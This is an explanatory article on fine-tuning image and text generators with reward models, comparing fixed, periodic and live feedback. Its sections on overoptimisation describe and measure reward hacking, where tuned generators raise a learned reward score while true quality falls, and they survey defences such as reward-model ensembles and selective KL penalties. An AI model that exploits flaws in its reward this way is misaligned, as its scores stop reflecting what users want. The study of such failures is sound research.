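# Fine-tuning generative models on a fixed reward model or on live user feedback when the target is unknown

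## Generators, reward models and three ways of supplying feedback

A generative model is a program that produces images, text, molecules or other outputs resembling the data its developers trained it on. People usually want more than resemblance. For example, a chemist wants molecules that act on a particular protein, and a designer wants pictures with a certain look. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an existing model toward such a goal. In reward-based fine-tuning, each output gets a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

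The score that matters, called the target reward, often depends on a person's judgment or a laboratory experiment, and each measurement takes time or money. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the target reward from past feedback. They can freeze the reward model and fine-tune the generator against it, or they can keep collecting feedback during fine-tuning. The choice matters most when nobody can say at the start which outputs are wanted.

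### What a generator is, and what fine-tuning changes

Mathematically, a generator is a probability distribution that assigns a probability p(x) to every possible output x, usually given a prompt. Each generation draws one sample from this distribution.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the sampler picks one. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that means "stop". A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps. At each step, the network computes the centre of a bell curve, from which the sampler draws a slightly cleaner version. Flow-matching models, common among recent image generators, follow a fixed path from the noise to the picture, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

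Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and therefore the probabilities at each of these steps. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the original training on new examples. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that reward-based fine-tuning drops the original loss and optimises the reward directly. They compare it with rejection sampling, which skips fine-tuning, generates many outputs and keeps the best. Rejection sampling works well if the untuned generator produces good outputs fairly often, but if only one output in ten thousand is good, finding one takes ten thousand draws on average.

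### From ratings and choices to a reward model

Feedback mostly comes as ratings or choices. A rating gives a number to a single output, such as a score from one to five or a laboratory measurement. Fitting a reward model to ratings is a regression problem. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treat each measurement as the true reward plus noise and fit a function with small squared error.

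Users can give feedback by choosing between outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such comparisons as the usual training data for text models. He also gives an example from image generation, where Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt and uses the user's choice as training data. Choosing is easier than rating consistently on a five-point scale over time, but it conveys less information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may simply be the less wrong of two wrong ones.

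The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output has a single underlying score r, and that choices reflect the scores noisily:

P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. To train the reward model, developers adjust the weights of the network that produces the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the network scores the chosen output 3 points above the rejected one and about 3.05 if 3 points below, so the choices to which the network gave a low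 probability have the most influence on its training.

A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts choices only from the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of its predictions. The model can therefore rank outputs, but its scores have no fixed threshold for "good enough".

### The KL-penalised objective

The obvious thing to do with a reward model is to maximise the expected reward. Taken literally, this puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring output. When the reward model is only an estimate, that output may well be one of its mistakes, and pushing on regardless leads to overoptimisation, where the model's score rises while the target reward falls. So the usual objective charges for moving away from a reference generator p₀, normally the generator as it stood before tuning:

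maximise E[r(x)] − λ·KL(p‖p₀), where KL(p‖p₀) is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over outputs x drawn from p.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as p puts more weight on outputs that p₀ rarely produces. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the objective for image generators in this form, with β in place of λ, and other authors write α.

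The best p has a closed form, which Lambert derives step by step. First write both terms as one average, E[r(x) − λ log(p(x)/p₀(x))]. Dividing by −λ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of E[log(p(x)/p₀(x)) − r(x)/λ]. Now pull the reward inside the logarithm, which leaves the log of p(x) divided by p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ). That denominator does not sum to one over all outputs, so divide it by its sum Z to make a proper distribution, p*. The correction adds a constant, −log Z, which does not depend on p. What remains is KL(p‖p*), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. Hence

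p*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Z.

The new probability of each output is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a generator draws a sunny harbour 90% of the time and a foggy one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the sunny harbour 0 and the foggy one 1. After fine-tuning, the generator draws the foggy harbour 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.25.

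If a third picture has an enormous reward but p₀ = 0, its new probability is still zero, because it is zero times a large number. The KL penalty also rules the picture out, since giving it any probability would mean dividing by zero in the KL term, which makes the penalty infinite. Tuning under this objective therefore reweights the pictures the generator could already produce and adds no new ones.

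Real networks rarely assign an output exactly zero probability, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance needs a reward about 21λ higher than everything else before it makes up half the draws. A training run that learns only from its own samples would first have to generate that output by chance before it could score it. In their work on feedback efficiency, Uehara and colleagues use this limit as a deliberate safeguard. They assign zero reward to anything the pre-trained model cannot produce, because they consider such a molecule or protein invalid. That seems right for drug design, but the same limit keeps a person with an unusual wish from getting the output they want.

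Calculating the probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation in diffusion models, so the penalty applies instead to each denoising step, including the initial draw of noise. Uehara and colleagues show in their tutorial that the exact optimum of this stepwise problem produces the same p* over finished outputs. Flow-matching models take deterministic steps, which leaves no randomness to penalise, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise without changing the distribution at any moment. Each step then follows a Gaussian distribution, and its KL penalty reduces to a weighted squared distance between the predictions of the tuned and reference networks.

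### Who supplies new information after training begins?

The objective doesn't specify where r comes from or whether it ever improves. That depends on the feedback regime. In the fixed regime, nobody supplies new information about the target once training has begun. In the periodic regime, the source of the target supplies it at intervals, and in the live regime, the source supplies it after every batch.

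In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested all three ways of supplying feedback on the same language model, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma. They had 200,000 training prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses and a simulated user chose one. The choices arrived in batches of 64.

In the fixed version, the team first gathered every choice on responses from the untuned model, then fitted the reward model, then tuned the generator against it. In the periodic version, they stopped after every 400 batches (25,600 choices), refitted the reward model on everything collected so far, and retuned the generator from its original weights. They then used the retuned generator to write the next responses. In the live version, both models took a small step after each batch of 64 choices, which is equivalent, in terms of feedback, to a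 period of one batch. The team notes that shorter periods give better results but that each period requires training both models again from scratch, which is why the live version updates them in place.

Periodic feedback is common in industry because the people who give it work to a schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers human preference data weekly for six weeks, and mentions that the data collection for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, had 14 stages. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) cites Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude as demonstrations that repeated rounds can improve a model significantly. Laboratories also work in rounds. Uehara and colleagues propose a loop for costly measurements in which the generator produces candidates, an experiment scores them, the results are used to update the reward model, and tuning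 then proceeds without further measurements until the next round. They observe that earlier work on tuning diffusion models had assumed a static reward model.

A fixed reward sometimes works as well as live feedback. Liu and colleagues train an image generator to draw the right number of objects, with reward 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested. An image with three cups earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. Apart from errors in the software that counts the cups, this reward measures the target exactly, so human feedback could add nothing. The choice of feedback method matters when the reward r is an estimate of the target.

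The simulated user in the DeepMind experiment was itself a frozen reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The experiment still counts as live because the simulator stood in for the unknown target. The team measured success by the simulator's preferences, but the learner saw only its choices and had to fit a reward model of its own. The result shows how quickly a learner can pick up an unknown standard, but not that actual people were pleased.

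### Two meanings of "online"

Many papers call their method "online", but they use the word in two senses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online learning from human feedback as collecting additional preference data adaptively, which provides fresh feedback. In much of the work on image generators, "online RL" (reinforcement learning) means only on-policy sampling, where the training samples come from the current generator, regardless of who or what scores them.

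Liu and colleagues use the word in this second sense. For each prompt, their current generator produces a group of images and a scorer rates them. Training then raises the probability of images that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The scorer is either a rule, like the one for counting, or PickScore, a reward model trained earlier on people's choices between images. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95% with no human feedback during training. Asghari and colleagues use the same arrangement in their fixed regime, where the generator trains on its own new samples and a frozen reward model scores them, but they call it "offline RLHF".

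| Procedure | Its authors' label | Scorer during tuning | New information about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | online RL | a rule or frozen PickScore | none |
| Asghari and colleagues, fixed | offline RLHF | frozen reward model | none |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | periodic RLHF | reward model refitted each period | 25,600 choices per period |
| Asghari and colleagues, live | online RLHF | reward model updated each batch | 64 choices per batch |

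The looser usage is widespread. *EditScore* (2025) presents a trained reward model as the key to online RL for image editing. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes language-model training in which each round produces thousands of new responses and a reward model selects the preferred ones in place of annotators. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it typical to train the reward model offline and then use it for feedback in the "online phase".

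On-policy sampling is useful because it focuses training on the outputs the generator currently makes. But the frozen reward model scores those outputs without any new human feedback, so if it undervalues fog at the first step, it still does at the five-thousandth. Progress on these methods has mostly meant getting closer to a known target. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one successor, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 steps, compared with 0.95 in 5,600 steps for the original method.

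A reward model can change during training without receiving new human feedback. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) alternates between updating the reward model and the generator, using high-quality reference images, to make it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed weakness. The reference images provide a standard, but nobody gives feedback on the generator's new outputs.

### A picture the user cannot describe

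*Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) starts from a common kind of user, who has a clear picture in mind but can't put it into words. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) adds that answering questions can help users form their wish as well as reveal it. For example, a woman who wants a picture of the harbour where she grew up might type "harbour at dusk" and get images that look like postcards. She knows only that none of them is right, but she would recognise the flat grey light and empty quay if she saw them.

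Under the fixed regime, the developer has already tuned the generator on other people's choices. If those people liked strong colour, every harbour she generates will be strongly coloured, however many she rejects, because her rejections do not change the generator. Further tuning against the same reward model would only add more orange.

With periodic feedback, she compares forty pairs of images before bed. They all come from the original generator, so most look like postcards, but some are duller than others and she picks those. Overnight, the system refits the reward model and retunes the generator. The next evening's pairs are greyer, and she can begin to judge details she couldn't before, such as how many people stand on the quay.

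In the live regime this happens within one sitting. She picks an overcast harbour over a sunset, and the next pair already leans slightly toward cloud. But she has to keep answering, and a careless click changes the generator too. A click also doesn't record why she chose an image. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* points out that if she picks one image for its composition and the next for its colour, the two picks send opposing signals when the second image's composition contradicts the first. And if the boats of her childhood lay on the mud at low tide, but the original generator never draws a boat on mud, her clicks cannot make it draw one under the KL-penalised objective.

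## Fine-tuning on a fixed reward model

Developers usually tune an image generator on human preferences with a fixed reward model. They pay people for labels, fit a reward model to the labels, freeze it, and tune the generator against its scores without further human input. This method is a poor fit for a user who has a specific image in mind, such as a woman picturing a particular harbour.

Developers often use a reward model that somebody else trained. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets of choices between images. ImageReward, a widely used reward model, was trained on 137,000 comparisons, and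 Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) was trained on 798,090 choices.

### Three ways to optimise a diffusion model

Black and colleagues treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the network has the prompt, the step number and a half-cleaned image, and its "action" is the slightly cleaner image that the sampler draws next. The reward arrives only when the image is finished. Each step is a draw from a bell curve, so the program can compute its probability exactly. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), therefore estimates the direction in which to change the weights by averaging this quantity over generated images:

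r(x₀) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ), where x₀ is the finished image and xₜ the image with t steps still to go.

The program generates an image, scores it, and adjusts the network to make each step that led to a high-scoring image more likely. This method, called a policy gradient, requires only a number from the scorer, so the scorer could be a neural network, a laboratory instrument or a program that measures file size.

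When Black and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to drop the background and smooth what was left. When they rewarded the aesthetics score, it turned photographs of animals into artistic drawings. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The untuned generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so it could not have learned from that prompt alone, but it improved because training on easier prompts carried over. Sharing weights across prompts thus makes rare outputs easier to learn, at least when the model sometimes succeeds at related prompts. The images also became more cartoon-like, which nobody had asked for. The team left overoptimisation to future work.

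DDPO does not use the reward model's gradient, which can be computed if the model is a neural network and shows how each pixel should change to raise the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduce DRaFT, which backpropagates this gradient through the denoising steps to update the generator's weights. DRaFT maximised the aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

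Going back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory and can make the gradients explode. Clark and colleagues found that going back through only the last step used computation most efficiently. A refinement, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times and combines the resulting gradients. With two noisy copies, it learned about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation. But a person's answer has no gradient, so this approach always needs a reward model or some other differentiable stand-in. The speed also made the generator fail sooner. Its images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture.

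Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, p*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = λ·log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + λ·log Z.

So the reward of an output equals λ times the logarithm of how much the best generator changes its probability, plus a constant. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Replacing p* with the generator p under training turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the generator itself:

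−log σ(λ·[log(p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺)) − log(p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻))]), where x⁺ is the chosen output and x⁻ the rejected one.

Suppose λ = 1, and tuning has doubled the probability of the chosen picture x⁺ and halved that of the rejected one. The bracket then equals log 4, so the generator implicitly predicts that people choose x⁺ 80% of the time.

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, adapts this to image generators by replacing the log-probabilities with denoising errors. As Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, the method adds noise to both images of a stored pair and measures how well the tuned and reference networks predict it. Training lowers the tuned network's error relative to the reference on the chosen image and raises it on the rejected one. Lamba and colleagues report that Wallace's team tuned Stable Diffusion XL on more than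 851,000 pairs from the public Pick-a-Pic collection. The tuned model beat the original on visual appeal and on following the prompt, even when the original had an extra refinement network.

Diffusion-DPO learns from stored comparisons, so its implied reward is as fixed as a frozen reward model. It also never samples from the current generator during training. Lamba and colleagues warn that the comparisons may become less relevant if the generator changes substantially.

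### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

All three methods date from 2023. Policy gradients have since returned in the form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method inside Flow-GRPO. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on it since mid-2025. GRPO replaces each image's raw reward with an "advantage" over the others for the same prompt:

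advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean score steadies training, but dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. Four images that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as images that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. So when the reward model gives images nearly equal scores, its random errors affect the generator as much as a real difference would.

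Some large systems now use GRPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that Wan-Image uses a variant that assigns credit more finely along the denoising path, and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes separate reinforcement-learning set-ups for generating and editing images. *Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style training as simpler and more stable, but its own system uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on written rubrics. Some researchers also still use back-propagation because it takes little compute.

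These methods differ mainly in how fast they raise the score. Whether a higher score helps the user depends on four premises:

- The labels cover the outputs that the tuned generator will make.
- The labellers want what the user wants.
- The target stays put.
- Optimisation stops while the reward model is still accurate.

### Do the labels cover the new outputs?

A reward model is least reliable far from the images that people labelled, and fine-tuning moves the generator away from those images. Uehara and colleagues point out in their tutorial that a static set of labels may leave a very large region uncovered. In that region, the generator can produce bad outputs that have high predicted rewards.

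Part of the gap comes from the age of the reward models' training data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that current reward models were mostly trained on the output of outdated generators. They cite findings that these reward models give high scores to smooth images with little detail. A developer who tunes a modern generator against one of them may be training it to produce less detailed images.

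Reward models can also miss defects that their training labels never taught them to notice. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly defective image for the same prompt. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which a model scored the clean image higher, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. ImageReward did best at 0.68, while HPS got 0.53 and the LAION aesthetics score got 0.42. An object detector used as a reward gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs, because it can still recognize an object such as a tennis racket when it is deformed.

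The same team tuned the image generator Janus-Pro against several of these rewards. Every run produced duplicated limbs, warped objects or blends such as a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly, because neither penalised the defects.

Despite this poor coverage, the tuned generators were better overall on a separate benchmark, WISE. Tuning on HPS alone raised the combined score from 0.28 to 0.36 and the realism score from 0.36 to 0.45. HPS still missed some defects, so Hong and colleagues used about 200 generated images, with and without defects, to build an extra reward that detects them. Adding it to HPS raised realism to 0.58. This gain took very few labels, but someone first had to look at the new images and notice what was wrong with them.

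### Whose taste do the labels record?

Labellers often disagree. Shen and colleagues quote agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for the data behind HPSv2. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste. A reward model that gives each image a single score cannot separate the two.

Tuning then exaggerates any majority preference. Suppose a generator draws bright and muted harbours equally often, and 60% of labellers choose the bright one. A Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ = 0.1, the optimal generator multiplies the odds of a bright harbour by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. It then draws bright harbours 98% of the time and muted ones, which 40% of labellers preferred, only 2% of the time. This happens even when the fit and the optimiser are both working correctly, because with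 a small λ the objective is maximised by drawing almost only the image with the higher average appeal.

Reward models can also favour features that few people would say they prefer. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore (a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic) to purple images, and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas.

### Does the target stay put?

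Fine-tuning on a fixed reward model assumes that the target stays the same. This is usually true of physical measurements. A molecule binds to a protein about as well this month as it did last month, and a count of four cups doesn't change. The assumption is weaker when the target is what a person wants, because people's aims can shift even while they look at the results. Lamba and colleagues list changing preferences among the field's open problems.

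A frozen reward model can accommodate some changes in the target without new labels. Many of these models score an image by how well it matches a text, so changing the text changes what they reward. Shen and colleagues use this in semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO). Their method scores the same image twice, once with a wanted quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference between the scores. A general bias toward red raises both scores, so it largely cancels out. SRPO works well according to the human ratings below, but only for changes that someone can describe in words.

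### Stopping in time

The best measurements of overoptimisation come from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and tuned a language model against each one. Because the gold model could score every response, they could measure the target reward throughout tuning.

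It rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning on a single round of labels, the gold score followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence of the tuned generator from the original, and R is the gain over the original. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. The formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

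The target reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b·ln d, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the reward is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is about 3.1, near d = 10.3. At d = 20 the reward is down to about 2.0, and beyond d = 28 the tuned generator is worse than the one the developer started with. With a better reward model, the peak and the decline come at larger d. Gao and colleagues found that they could hold a constant across reward models of different sizes, so that only b changed. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example moves the peak to about d = 20 and raises it to about 5.0.

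Ordinary measurement error does not explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that if the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score would still raise the true reward, though by less than the score rises. Since their curves turn downward, they conclude that there must be another cause. Outputs that the reward model systematically overrates would produce this downturn.

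In these experiments, increasing the KL penalty, the obvious remedy, only limited how far the generator moved from the original. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Limiting the distance helps a developer who knows where to stop. But the developer sees only the reward model's score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks, and Gao and colleagues could fit a and b only because they had the gold scores. In practice, a developer needs new measurements from people or the laboratory to check whether the peak has passed.

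Image generators fail in the same way, and papers about them usually call it reward hacking. Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a strong open image generator, with HPS as the reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated images for 500 prompts, and the table gives the share they rated "excellent". ReFL is a relative of DRaFT that scores a predicted version of the finished image, and DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO.

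| Method | HPS score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The three standard methods raised the HPS score, but annotators rated the results lower, although for DRaFT-LV the drop in rating is small enough to be due to chance. SRPO left the HPS score unchanged and raised the overall rating more than fivefold. The team developed SRPO and wrote their own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so the size of SRPO's lead deserves some caution, but the mismatch between HPS and the annotators' ratings is harder to dismiss.

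Other recent work reports the same problem. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that DRaFT-LV raises the HPS score while other metrics and visible quality get worse. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, rewarded a generator for legible lettering and got noisy, unrealistic shopfronts with blurred backgrounds. *PAST* (August 2026) still describes the problem as unresolved.

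### What ensembles of reward models can fix

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust any output on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's set-up with five reward models. All five were trained on the same labels, but with different random initial weights and with the data in a different order. In some runs the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

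They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models score an answer 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0. If the 5.0 is a mistake, it still raises the average to 3.1. The lowest score is 2.0, and the average minus 0.5 times the variance is 2.1.

For best-of-n sampling, which is rejection sampling with n answers, the lowest-score and variance rules removed overoptimisation at every n tested, up to 12,500. Averaging failed to do so when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules alone only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. On this evidence, an ensemble is well worth the modest effort of training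 a few more copies of the reward model.

But if all three reward models give a bad answer 5.0, every rule returns 5.0. Models trained on the same labels are likely to make the same mistakes, and the bear-headed humans show that even differently built rewards can do so. An ensemble also doesn't correct for the labellers' taste. If most people like bright harbours, five accurate models of what most people like will all score bright harbours highly.

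GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, uses disagreement more sparingly. It compares how highly the main reward model ranks an image within its batch with how highly ImageReward and the aesthetics score rank it. It applies the KL penalty only to the images that the main model ranks suspiciously high by comparison, about 10% of the batch, and it periodically updates the reference generator. This leaves the other images free to move toward higher rewards, and in their experiments it prevented reward hacking without slowing training. However, ImageReward and the aesthetics score got 0.68 and 0.42 on Hong's test for defects, so GARDO might not catch malformed limbs.

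### The case for a fixed reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a large number of scores. In Clark's comparison, DDPO used 50,000 to raise the aesthetics score on prompts naming 45 animals. At five seconds each, a person would need about 69 hours to supply them. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* calls human feedback during training impractical, which is right if a person has to score every image. Training on live feedback also needs a reward model, to score the images that people haven't rated, so the two approaches differ in whether the reward model gets new labels.

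With a frozen model, developers pay for the labels once and everyone can reuse them. Many of the experiments above used HPSv2 on generators that did not exist when its labellers made their choices. This creates a coverage problem, but it also saves a lot of new labelling. Users only have to type a prompt to benefit from several hundred thousand choices made by other people. Most users probably want much the same things, such as the right number of fingers, legible lettering and the objects they asked for.

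A frozen model also makes the result easier to inspect. The developer can generate thousands of images before release, look for failures, and ship the generator that passed. Hong and colleagues found the malformed limbs this way. A generator that keeps learning from each user has no final version to check. Clark and colleagues argue that fast optimisers also help people fix a reward, because they expose its flaws sooner. DRaFT stores its changes in a small set of added weights, which a developer can scale down to make the tuning milder.

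A generator can adapt to individual users' tastes even after its training ends. Dang and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, which records which user made each choice. For each user, a vision-language model turns a few of these choices into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The team fed the embeddings into an image generator, Stable Cascade, through additional layers and tuned it with the Diffusion-DPO loss on many users at once. The generator thus learned to vary its images with the embedding. The system can then compute an embedding for a new user from as few as four choices, without changing the generator's weights.

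This method, called PPD, won an average of 76% of comparisons against untuned Stable Cascade. It is the best answer so far to the complaint that a fixed reward model favors the majority's taste, and it needs only four choices from a new user, which is much less work than an evening of giving feedback. However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons, not the users. Since Stable Cascade had received no preference tuning, some of the gain may also come from making images that nearly everyone likes better. PPD learned its range of tastes from the people in Pick-a-Pic, so it can quickly place a new user among them, but its training doesn't cover a user who wants something that none of them ever chose between.

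## What an unknown target is and how it changes the objective

A target can be unknown for different reasons. A laboratory looking for a brighter fluorescent protein knows exactly what to measure but can't measure it very often. A woman looking for a picture of her childhood harbour would recognise the right one at once but can't describe what is in it. These situations call for different kinds of feedback, and sometimes for a different definition of success.

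### Four kinds of unknown target

Green fluorescent protein is a chain of 237 amino acids. With 20 types of amino acid, about 10³⁰⁸ chains of that length are possible, and each has a definite brightness that an experiment can measure with some error. Uehara and colleagues use this protein as a test case, with a limit of 2,000 measurements in four rounds of 500. The measurements come from a trained model instead of a laboratory.

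Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Here, every possible protein is a machine. Classical methods assume there are few enough machines to try each one. There are 10³⁰⁸ possible proteins, so the learner needs a reward model to predict a protein's brightness from measurements of other proteins.

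The harbour is a target that the user recognises but cannot describe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a simpler case on the podcast TalkRL. He would have no idea how to write a program that finds a waterfall in a grid of pixels, though anyone can see whether a picture contains one. The natural feedback for such a target is a choice between two outputs. The formal problem is a duelling bandit, in which the learner tries two options and finds out only which one the user prefers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) treat choices between a language model's answers this way. They point out that rating is easier than creating, so people may be able to steer a generator toward outputs they could not have made themselves.

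A target can also differ between users. A prior represents this variation as a probability distribution over the rewards that a new user might have. Suppose 60% of users like bright harbours and 40% like muted ones, and each user picks their favourite 90% of the time. Before a new user answers, the chance that she likes muted harbours is 40%. If she picks a muted one, the chance rises to 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 86%, and a second muted pick raises it to 98%.

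In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) build a learner on this principle. It turns a stored set of comparisons into a prior over rewards, then updates the prior with new comparisons. Their model allows for raters who choose carelessly and for raters whose idea of the reward differs from the true one. For language models, they interpret this difference as the gap between one user and the population that supplied the stored preferences. The stored comparisons should count less as this gap widens. A learner can also work without a prior. In *PAPA*, Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues (2026) argue that learning a reward model usually takes more preference data than is feasible to collect, so they tune a diffusion model directly on a user's live feedback.

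Finally, some users form the target as they give feedback. Someone choosing a logo may have no opinion about typefaces until she has seen a dozen of them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a simple version, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and learns from experience how rewarding each one is, while a robot sees her choices but not her rewards. Her early choices are partly experiments, so a system that treats them as settled preferences will misjudge what she wants. The rewards in that paper stay fixed while she learns about them. But if seeing logos changes what someone would enjoy, the reward itself varies with time, and her earlier answers describe an outdated target.

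A real request often combines several of these. The woman can't describe her harbour, her taste may be rare, and she may remember more of the scene as she looks at pictures. The developer's choice of formal problem still matters because it determines how the learner treats conflicting answers. Suppose there are ten votes for a bright harbour and ten for a muted one. In a bandit problem, these are noisy measurements of one quantity, and the learner averages them. With a prior over users, the learner can attribute the votes to two groups with different tastes. With a changing reward, it can attribute them all to one person who changed her mind halfway.

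### Which outputs count

When the reward is unknown, the learner produces a series of generators p₁, p₂, …, p_T, each of which depends on the answers so far. The value J(p) of each one is its score on the KL-penalised objective, with the true reward in place of an estimate. Let p* be the generator with the highest value, which is the one that tuning on the true reward would produce. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of it:

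cumulative regret = Σₜ [J(p*) − J(pₜ)], added up over all T rounds

simple regret = J(p*) − J(p_final), where p_final is the generator that the learner hands over at the end.

Some authors divide cumulative regret by T to get the average regret per round, as Uehara and colleagues do in the guarantee they prove for their method, SEIKO.

Cumulative regret is the right measure if every output affects the user. For example, if a program drafts someone's letters each morning and learns from her corrections, she loses time whenever a draft is bad. Simple regret is right if only the final generator matters, as in a laboratory where nobody will use the failed designs.

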